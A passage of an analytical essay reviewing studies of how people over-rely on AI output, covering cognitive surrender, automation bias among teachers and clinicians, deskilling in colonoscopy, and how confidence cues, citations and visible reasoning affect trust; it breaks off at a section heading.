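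Tri-System Theory adds System 3, which is reasoning done by software outside the brain. Shaw and Nave define it as external, automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning that it responds to what the user does. Its output can replace a person's own deliberation or contribute to it, for instance by revealing a contradiction that makes her think again.

The theory distinguishes several ways of getting from a question to an answer. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. Suppose five friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One of them offloads the arithmetic if she decides that the two who drank wine should pay for it, then uses a calculator for the division. Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own judgment. The same friend surrenders if she photographs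 the bill, asks a chatbot who owes what, and reads out the result. Shaw and Nave reserve the term autopilot for cases in which the person sends the question straight to the AI without thinking about it first.

They also distinguish automation bias, which concerns particular errors of omission or commission, from surrender, a broader dependence in which the user stops deliberating. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Anyone who copies a chatbot's wrong answer has made a commission error, but whether she has also surrendered depends on what she was thinking.

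The experiments offer only indirect evidence of that. Shaw and Nave classified trials by their results. They counted a trial as surrender if the participant followed a wrong answer from the chatbot, and as offloading if she overrode it and answered correctly. This rule counts someone as surrendering even if she carefully worked out 10 cents herself, then asked the chatbot to make sure and saw the same figure, and it counts someone as offloading even if she solved the problem alone and opened the chat out of curiosity. The rule also leaves out every trial on which the chatbot was right, where unthinking acceptance may be just as common.

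A questionnaire about trust would not show whether users defer to a chatbot. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* argues that a user may distrust a chatbot and still let it steer her thinking, out of habit or to save effort.

The results may not require a third system. A participant who wanted to save effort, and thought ChatGPT was better at puzzles than she was, would also ask it often, copy most of what it produced, and check more if she were paid and told about her mistakes. Shaw and Nave argue that surrender goes beyond saving effort because the person no longer constructs an answer. To show this, researchers would need to observe participants' reasoning, perhaps by asking them to explain their answers before and after they open the chat.

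### When copying the chatbot pays

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Where a system is statistically better than its user, they write, deferring to it may even be optimal. Their own figures show how good this chatbot would have to be. If it is right on a share p of the questions, and people treat its answers as they did in Study 1, then

accuracy with access = 71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p)

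People without access got 45.8% right, so access begins to help when

p = (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36

A chatbot therefore raises average accuracy if it is right on more than about 36% of the questions, even though people who ask it copy four in five of the wrong answers it gives them. The table compares these people with someone who asks every time and copies every answer.

| Chatbot is right on | Accuracy of people who behave as in Study 1 | Accuracy of someone who copies everything |
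|---|---|---|
| 20% of questions | 39.4% | 20% |
| 36% | 45.7% | 36% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 50% |
| 80% | 63.1% | 80% |
| 95% | 69.0% | 95% |

Once the chatbot is right on more than about 52% of the questions, the person who copies every answer scores higher than the others. The others lose points mainly because they don't consult it on nearly half of the questions, so with a good chatbot they would lose more points by not asking than by not checking its answers.

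The calculation assumes that people behave the same whatever the error rate. This is unlikely if they get feedback, since most people would presumably stop relying on a chatbot they could see was wrong four times in five. It is more plausible without feedback, because many of Jones and colleagues' participants kept accepting answers from an assistant that was never right.

The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. In Study 3, the group with money and feedback was right 64.2% of the time without the chatbot, 81.0% when the chatbot was correct, and 45.5% when it was wrong, which puts their threshold at about 53%. The control group was right 42.4% of the time alone, and its threshold was about 31%. The chatbot, which was right about half the time, raised the control group's accuracy by seven points but had no effect on the accuracy of the group with money and feedback. These thresholds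 are rough because each baseline comes from a single question per person.

Participants knew none of these numbers. Someone who had found ChatGPT reliable for ordinary sums had some reason to expect the same here, and could hardly have guessed that researchers had instructed the chatbot to be wrong half the time. Her deference may have been reasonable given what she knew, even when it led to a wrong answer.

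Counting correct answers also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is reasonable for a quiz but not for a forager asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar mushroom. She misses some food if the chatbot wrongly calls the mushroom poisonous, but she could die if it wrongly calls it safe. She should leave the mushroom alone unless she has a chatbot that is far more than 36% accurate.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received wrong AI advice became less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, even when they earned money for accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so it remains unknown whether advice that is usually right has the same effect.

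The calculation also leaves out what people learn by working out answers themselves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. It attributes the loss to cognitive surrender, because calculators and search engines brought large gains in efficiency without a similar decline. The paper infers this from patterns across a large population, and the student data do not show who surrendered and who merely offloaded. But if the inference is right, a student could answer more accurately with a chatbot this term and then do worse without it in the exam.

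### Faces, trivia and software

A chatbot that is right half the time can still help with an open question, where a person working alone may be right less often, but on a question with two equally likely answers its advice is no better than a coin toss. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) gave 295 participants advice of this second kind. Participants saw 80 faces, half real and half AI-generated, and were asked which were which. Each face came with guidance supposedly from people or from an AI. Both kinds of guidance were correct only half the time, so participants could safely have ignored them.

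People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones when they received the AI guidance, but trust in other people made no difference among those who received the human guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people, which would fit the machine heuristic. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because a scale of attitudes to AI and a scale of trust in people measure different things, and one may predict behaviour better than the other. The result does agree, on a task without arithmetic, with Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trust AI more are more easily misled by it.

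Expert quiz players made much better use of their AI agents. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 24 matches in which 23 experts played alongside 16 agents. They recorded two decisions that most experiments don't separate. A player could delegate a question to an agent before seeing any answer, or look at an agent's suggestion and decide whether to adopt it. A player who delegates can go only by what she expects of the agent, while one deciding whether to adopt a suggestion can also judge the answer, as Shaw and Nave's participants could once they had opened the chat.

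Across 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions, the combined teams did better than either the people or the agents alone. Players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from correct suggestions and relied too much on misleading ones in 1.5% of cases. These rates suggest that people don't automatically copy a machine's mistakes whenever an AI is available. However, the rates may not be strictly comparable with the 79.8% from Study 1, and the players were specialists who had a good chance of knowing the answer themselves.

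The quiz players also saw how confident the AI reported being in its answers. But when player and AI disagreed, that confidence was hardly better than chance at showing whether the AI was right, so it was least informative when players most needed it. Agreement could mislead them too. When an AI suggestion matched a player's wrong first answer, under-reliance, the failure to take up correct help, rose to 60.7%. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some participants in Shaw and Nave's laboratory who had already thought of 10 cents may have accepted the chatbot's answer for the same reason.

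In all these experiments, a person could reject one answer and start afresh with the next question. On a long project, however, later work builds on each output a person accepts. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, used surveys and focus groups to study 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. The students worked in teams of four or five for a semester to design and build a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI.

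Some students described giving up their judgment gradually. They first let the AI make design decisions, and then accepted code they could not evaluate. Eventually they were stuck with a program they had created but did not understand, so they relied on the AI even more. They felt ashamed and frustrated, and one student called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". Cassee and colleagues identify three conditions that pushed students toward this reliance: unfamiliar technology, deadlines outside their control and the expectation that they would use AI.

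Refusing an output had become harder for these students. A student who rejected the AI's code late in the project would have had to understand the rest of the program before she could replace it, with a deadline approaching. Her earlier deference had left her knowing less about the system, and that knowledge was her main alternative to relying on the AI. By then she might have trusted the AI very little and still needed it to finish.

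The evidence comes from students' own accounts in a single course, with no comparison group that worked without AI, so it can't show how common this spiral is. The surveys' fixed-answer questions did not detect it, and Cassee and colleagues learned of it only from what students wrote and said in their own words. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure reliance only with rating scales.

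Other students kept using their own judgment or started using it again. Relaxed deadlines and a lecture and lab session on working with AI gave some of them time to learn the technologies they had been leaving to the AI. They edited its plans before it wrote any code, asked it to explain what it had produced, and had it work in steps small enough to test.

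## Teachers and clinicians who review AI output

The software students in Victoria ended up with code they could not judge. A teacher marking an exercise or a doctor reading a scan, by contrast, has training that lets her compare an output with what she knows, and she usually has the formal power to override the system's recommendation. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist interviewed for Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), calls the promise that a human will check the AI's work "the standard reassurance". Some laws require such a check.

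### Harsh and lenient grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested that reassurance on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some exercises had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told the mark came from a colleague or an algorithm. Each teacher then gave the grade she thought the work deserved.

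The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. If the fair grade was 8, a teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 7 was one point off, and one who left it at 5 was three points off.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers were about 1.4 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given it, and about 1.6 if they thought an algorithm had. The difference was about 14% before adjustment for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, and 22% (0.3 points) after. When the mark was too lenient, the averages were about 1.9 for the colleague and 1.8 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be chance. The lenient result is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis of all the teachers together found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

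The label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' errors. When they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they corrected only about half of the three-point mistake, even though they had the list of right and wrong answers in front of them. They corrected little more than a third of the lenient mistake. Several teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade, which might explain why they left generous marks alone but hardly explains why they left harsh ones.

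Megalokonomou explains the asymmetry by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". After grading, the teachers rated the ability, fairness and other qualities of whoever gave the first mark, and a statistical analysis attributed about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. But teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both situations, though by less when the mark was harsh, so perceived ability doesn't easily explain why they followed the algorithm more closely. Some may also have chosen ratings that justified the grade they had just given. Teachers may instead have put a colleague's harsh mark down to a bad mood and assumed that an algorithm doesn't have moods, but the experiment did not test this.

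The label clearly affected how teachers responded to harsh grades if they were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, rated their technological skills highly or taught humanities. It made little difference among the others. Monash Business School reports that the younger, more qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the margins of error overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. Their estimates also measure the label's effect on each group, so a strongly affected group could still correct as many harsh AI grades as another. The study gives no sign that confidence with technology made teachers less likely to defer to the AI.

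The teachers were not enthusiastic about AI grading either. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. As in Milella and Cabitza's survey, people's general opinions of automation poorly predicted their particular decisions.

These teachers had a nearly perfect indicator of reliability and could enter any grade they liked without losing anything. Real marking rarely comes with a list of which answers are right. It also involves fatigue and time pressure, which Goulas and colleagues think could either increase reliance on AI or prompt more independent judgment. Unlike the clerk in the invented example of checking, who bore the losses from her own mistakes, a teacher who lets a harsh grade stand leaves the student to bear the loss. A teacher who considered only the consequences for herself would therefore have little reason to check.

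### Doctors who had studied AI's mistakes

A trial in Pakistan suggests that teaching doctors how AI goes wrong is not enough to prevent automation bias, though similar training might help teachers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional medical resources and could also choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

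Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in then scored each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and proposed next steps.

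The doctors scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the three planted errors account for the whole difference in scores, the doctors lost about 28 points on each case that contained one.

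However, no group worked without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. Suppose a doctor would score 75% on a case alone, 85% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice. The two scores with advice differ by 20 points, but the wrong advice lowered her score by only 10. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger difference between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but that difference overstates the bias if correct advice helped the other group.

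*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below the baseline.

Experience seems to protect doctors from following wrong AI suggestions better than a course does, though only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures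 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experts can also defer too little to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists did no better on average when they had AI predictions, partly because they gave those predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own information. But if a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an image, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. A hospital that only warned these radiologists against trusting AI too much might make their diagnoses worse.

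An AI can make doctors more accurate overall and still cause many of their remaining errors, because they sometimes follow it when it is wrong. This happened in a 2023 study of knee MRI scans. Suppose a doctor working alone misreads 12 scans in 100. With AI, she avoids 9 of those errors but makes 3 new ones. She now misreads 6 scans, 3 of them because she copied the AI.

Feedback might help her recognise such errors, since it greatly reduced reliance on a consistently wrong assistant in the study by Jones and colleagues. But it did not help the doctors in two experiments led by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country. An AI labelled some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not, although all of them were equally sensitive. The doctors gave the treatment and saw who recovered. According to Digital Health Insights, they still misjudged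 how well it worked, even in the second experiment, where it had no effect. They also seemed no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study. Medical feedback is harder to use than quiz feedback because a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway. A doctor can discover that the treatment is useless only by comparing recovery rates across many patients.

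### A traffic light for each diagnosis

A warning at the right moment may help doctors who can't learn from outcomes which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The doctors again had six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

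The doctors with the lights scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial did not separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. But the result fits the clerk's arithmetic, in which flagging the riskier outputs made checking worthwhile without requiring the clerk to check every output.

The light is itself an automated output. If the three models make the same mistake about a rare disease, a wrong diagnosis gets a green light, and a doctor who has learned to look closely only at diagnoses with a red light will miss it. That is an omission error, the kind Skitka's students made.

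### Colonoscopies without AI

Reviewers in these trials could use their own judgment as an alternative to the AI's output, whether or not they did. Repeated deference may weaken that judgment. A doctor who looks only at what the AI flags can't offer a second opinion, so the hospital in effect has one check on each patient when it thinks it has two.

The best-known evidence for this concern comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the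 centres used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

The share of colonoscopies that detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it.

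But this was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to accept more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, so the patients and the pace of work may have differed. The analysis adjusted for only some factors, including patients' age and sex. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their looking. Two of the centres started with higher detection rates and saw them fall further, as one would expect if their early results had been unusually good by chance.

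The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than on the days without AI but still below the 28.4% from before its introduction. That shortfall could be chance. But if the only change were that doctors paid less attention on days without AI, examinations with AI should have matched or beaten the old rate, since AI raised detection by about eight points on average in earlier randomised trials. Something else may have lowered detection on all days in the second period, or the doctors may have searched less carefully even when the software was on.

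In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because recording them needs no laboratory analysis.

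| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved significantly while they had AI, but no other change was significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest effect in that group.

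Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. A hospital that uses AI almost every day would still have a problem, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones whenever the software failed.

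### When explanations help

Another remedy is to have the system explain each recommendation, so that reviewers can judge it rather than just accept it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested this with 200 people who classified prices with help from an AI. Some of them saw which features had influenced each recommendation. A tool that priced flats might show, for example, that the floor area had raised its estimate and the street had lowered it. The researchers looked for cases in which someone abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

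The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced this kind of mistake. But they also made people think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more mistakes. No comparable effects appeared when the AI was right and the person had been wrong. The participants were not experts defending a professional judgment, so doctors might respond differently.

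The clerk's arithmetic helps explain why the effects conflict. Checking an output would have saved her 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4 on average but cost 10, so she didn't check. An explanation that cut the cost of a check to 3 would make checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also led her to believe that the system was wrong only 5% of the time, she would expect a check to save only 2, and would go back to accepting every output. Believing that the system was responsible for any loss would discourage her from checking in the same way.

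Explanations help most when they make checking an answer easier than solving the task, as the highlighted path did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest maze. An AI that warns of a clash between two drugs could do the same by showing the doctor where both appear in the patient's prescriptions. A paragraph about why a rash looks like eczema is less useful, since she can judge it only by examining the rash herself. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it.

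Knowledge also makes an explanation easier to check. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they know, but other people may treat it as part of the evidence.

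However, reviewers can leave errors in place even when the output is easy to check. The Greek teachers only had to count the correct answers on a list, and many still left part of the error uncorrected.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Columbia DBMI reports that the doctors in Xu's study deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own opinion, particularly if it came with an explanation. An obvious remedy is to make people answer first.

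*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this along with other designs that interrupt quick acceptance, such as making people wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its software by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the most effective ones.

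A reviewer who answers before seeing the output has something to compare it with, and a disagreement is a reason to look again. Answering first also keeps her in practice, which might prevent the kind of decline that Budzyń and colleagues suspect, though none of these studies tested that. She may still give up a correct answer after seeing the output, and Matschak and colleagues' measure counts people who do.

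Committing to an answer can also make people too reluctant to change it, as some of the quiz players studied by Gor and colleagues were. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues already gave AI too little weight, and an answer-first rule could lead them to give it even less. The rule suits tasks where the AI's errors are harmful and the reviewer is good enough to catch them.

Reviewers can't easily form their own judgment before seeing the software's advice when that advice arrives continuously. During a colonoscopy, the software marks tissue as it comes into view, so the doctor has no time to reach her own conclusion first. She could examine each section once without the software and once with it, but the patient would have to undergo a longer examination.

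A teacher who grades every exercise before seeing the AI's mark saves no time, and a school that bought the software to save time may press her to skip that step. She could instead grade a random tenth of the exercises this way. Over a term, she would learn roughly how often the AI is too harsh, and so whether to check the rest more closely.

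## Chatbot and search answers and the signs of reliability they carry

Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado usually has nothing to compare the answer with, unlike a teacher who doubts an AI's mark and can look at the exercise herself. Unless they know Colorado water law, they have to judge the answer by signs of reliability, such as how sure it sounds and whether it cites a source.

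### What a single answer leaves out

A search engine responds to a question with a list of links. The top results might include a state government page, a law firm's post from 2014 and a gardening forum where two people disagree. Before opening any of them, the searcher has some idea who wrote each page, how old it is and whether the sources agree. A chatbot usually gives one reply in an even tone. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a reply hides choices about what to include. Users may then mistake a selection for an objective answer, and they cannot easily notice what is missing.

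Checking an answer with a second chatbot may not help much. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which models from different families were asked for a metaphor for time and all gave one of two answers. Models that learn from similar data may also share mistakes. Their agreement is then weak evidence that an answer is correct, as when a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow.

A list of links has faults too, since the search engine decides what to show first and a hurried searcher may read only the top result. Chatbot users can ask for sources or for the opposing view. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, points out that they can also regenerate an answer or look up the facts elsewhere, whereas users of many older decision aids had no way to check before they had to decide. But a chatbot user has to think of asking, while a list of links shows everyone a variety of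 results.

Readers can still judge a chatbot's reply by the quality of its writing, but this cue can mislead them. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that people treat fluent, coherent language as a sign of intelligence and reliability. This habit works fairly well with human writers. For example, an email supposedly from a bank is probably a fraud if it is full of spelling mistakes. But a chatbot writes equally well when it is wrong. Their argument is based on earlier research, not a new experiment.

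Users could judge a chatbot by its past accuracy instead of its prose, but they may not find out how accurate it has been. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner sees the error after every wash and can allow for it. A chatbot's user may ask about rainwater on Monday and a rash on Tuesday, and never learn whether either answer was right.

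Developers can add other cues to an answer, including a stated confidence level, hedged wording, citations and the model's reasoning. Each is useful only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. The clerk in the invented example received 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong. If her system had displayed "90% confident" beside every output, it would have been calibrated, but the scores would not have helped her choose which outputs to check. If it had displayed 99% every time, it would have been overconfident by nine percentage points.

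The flag in that example picked out 20 outputs, of which 12 were right, and left 80, of which 78 were right. A calibrated system would therefore display 60% beside the flagged outputs and 97.5% beside the others. Suppose it displays 80% beside the flagged ones instead. The standard measure, expected calibration error, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

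calibration error = (20 ÷ 100) × |80 − 60| + (80 ÷ 100) × |97.5 − 97.5| = 4 points

To decide which answers to check, the clerk also needs discrimination, which means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The clerk's flag scores about 0.83. Showing 90% beside every answer scores only 0.5, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

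### What models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares the confidence of language models with the confidence of people who read their answers. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen letter. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see either number.

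In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The table gives the discrimination scores.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
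| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence predicted their mistakes fairly well, but very little of this information reached the people reading the explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who had found chatbots reliable on easier questions could not have known this. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. All three models are now old, so the exact gaps may not hold for current chatbots.

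In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations that another 179 people read. Each explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by long reasoning, short reasoning or none. People were more confident when the wording was more certain, and also when the explanation was longer. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, so the extra text made them more confident without helping them spot errors.

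*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared many more phrases by asking people whether they would rely on an answer that began with each one.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. "I would answer it's" doesn't express certainty, yet about two-thirds of people relied on it, so people seem to treat an answer without a warning as fairly confident.

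Hedged wording can therefore change what people believe, but it improves their judgment only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a model by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. No participant used a chatbot that hedged this way, and people might come to ignore its warnings if they saw too many.

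Participants' own answers in the multiple-choice experiments did not become more accurate when they could better judge the model's answers, even in the subset where the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39% of the time. Like the clerk who has a flag but no way to check, participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but had only their own limited knowledge to replace it with.

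Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than its internal confidence warrants. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones, which may teach models to be too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has produced an answer, the most likely next text may be text that supports it.

### Citations and contradictions

A citation can indicate that an answer is reliable and give the user another source to check. It could also mislead users who take the mere presence of a link as proof. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested which of these happens.

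Researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources and took it as a bad sign when an answer contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Each participant saw a mixture of right and wrong responses, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

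Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links made people rely more on its right answers, though not as much as explanations did, and rely less on its wrong ones.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. The evidence for this is weaker, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Those contradictions occurred naturally in text the researchers collected from real chatbots, so something else about those three questions may have made people more cautious.

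The result for links counts against Ghosh and colleagues' suggestion that references may make users feel the system has already done the checking. But both links and explanations made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is roughly what Ghosh and colleagues describe. People in an experiment also have little to do other than open links. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI search in which participants rarely clicked on links.

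Links also help only if the sources support the answer. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and statements that the sources did not support. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts an incident in which lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. An invented citation is as reassuring as a real one to someone who doesn't look it up. The lawyers could have discovered the problem by looking up any one of the cases, and they were much better placed to do so than most chatbot users.

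### Visible reasoning

Many recent models generate intermediate text, known as chain of thought, before their final answer. This lets them work through a problem and often improves their accuracy. Some chatbots show the user this text, while others show a summary or only a label such as "analysing".

Lack and colleagues argue that displays of reasoning encourage deference. Text that resembles a person thinking ("I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering…") can lead users to see the system as able to reason, and so as suitable for decisions they would not hand to a calculator. Lack and colleagues do not claim that visible reasoning necessarily increases deference, since people regard many others as capable of thought but would not ask them to calculate a dose of medicine. In their account, people defer to a system that seems able to reason when they also believe it knows more than they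 do.

They also object that the displayed reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a user may be wrong to read it as a record of the process. This matters less when the user can check the steps herself, as with the prices of the bat and the ball, than when the reasoning is about which of two jobs would make her happier.

Researchers could test the argument directly by showing people identical answers with and without the chain of thought and measuring how often they followed the wrong ones. The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close, because its explanations were supporting details of the kind chatbots routinely supply, and they increased reliance on wrong answers. The effect of length in the study by Steyvers and colleagues is consistent with that result. But neither experiment presented the text as a record of the system thinking, so they can't show whether resemblance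 to a human mind adds to the effect of a long and plausible explanation.

Some evidence also favours showing the reasoning. If people rely less on an answer that contradicts itself, hiding the reasoning would remove one of the few warnings they notice. Lack and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. A narrower rule might be better, under which a chatbot shows its steps where the user can check them.

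### Questions with no answer to look up

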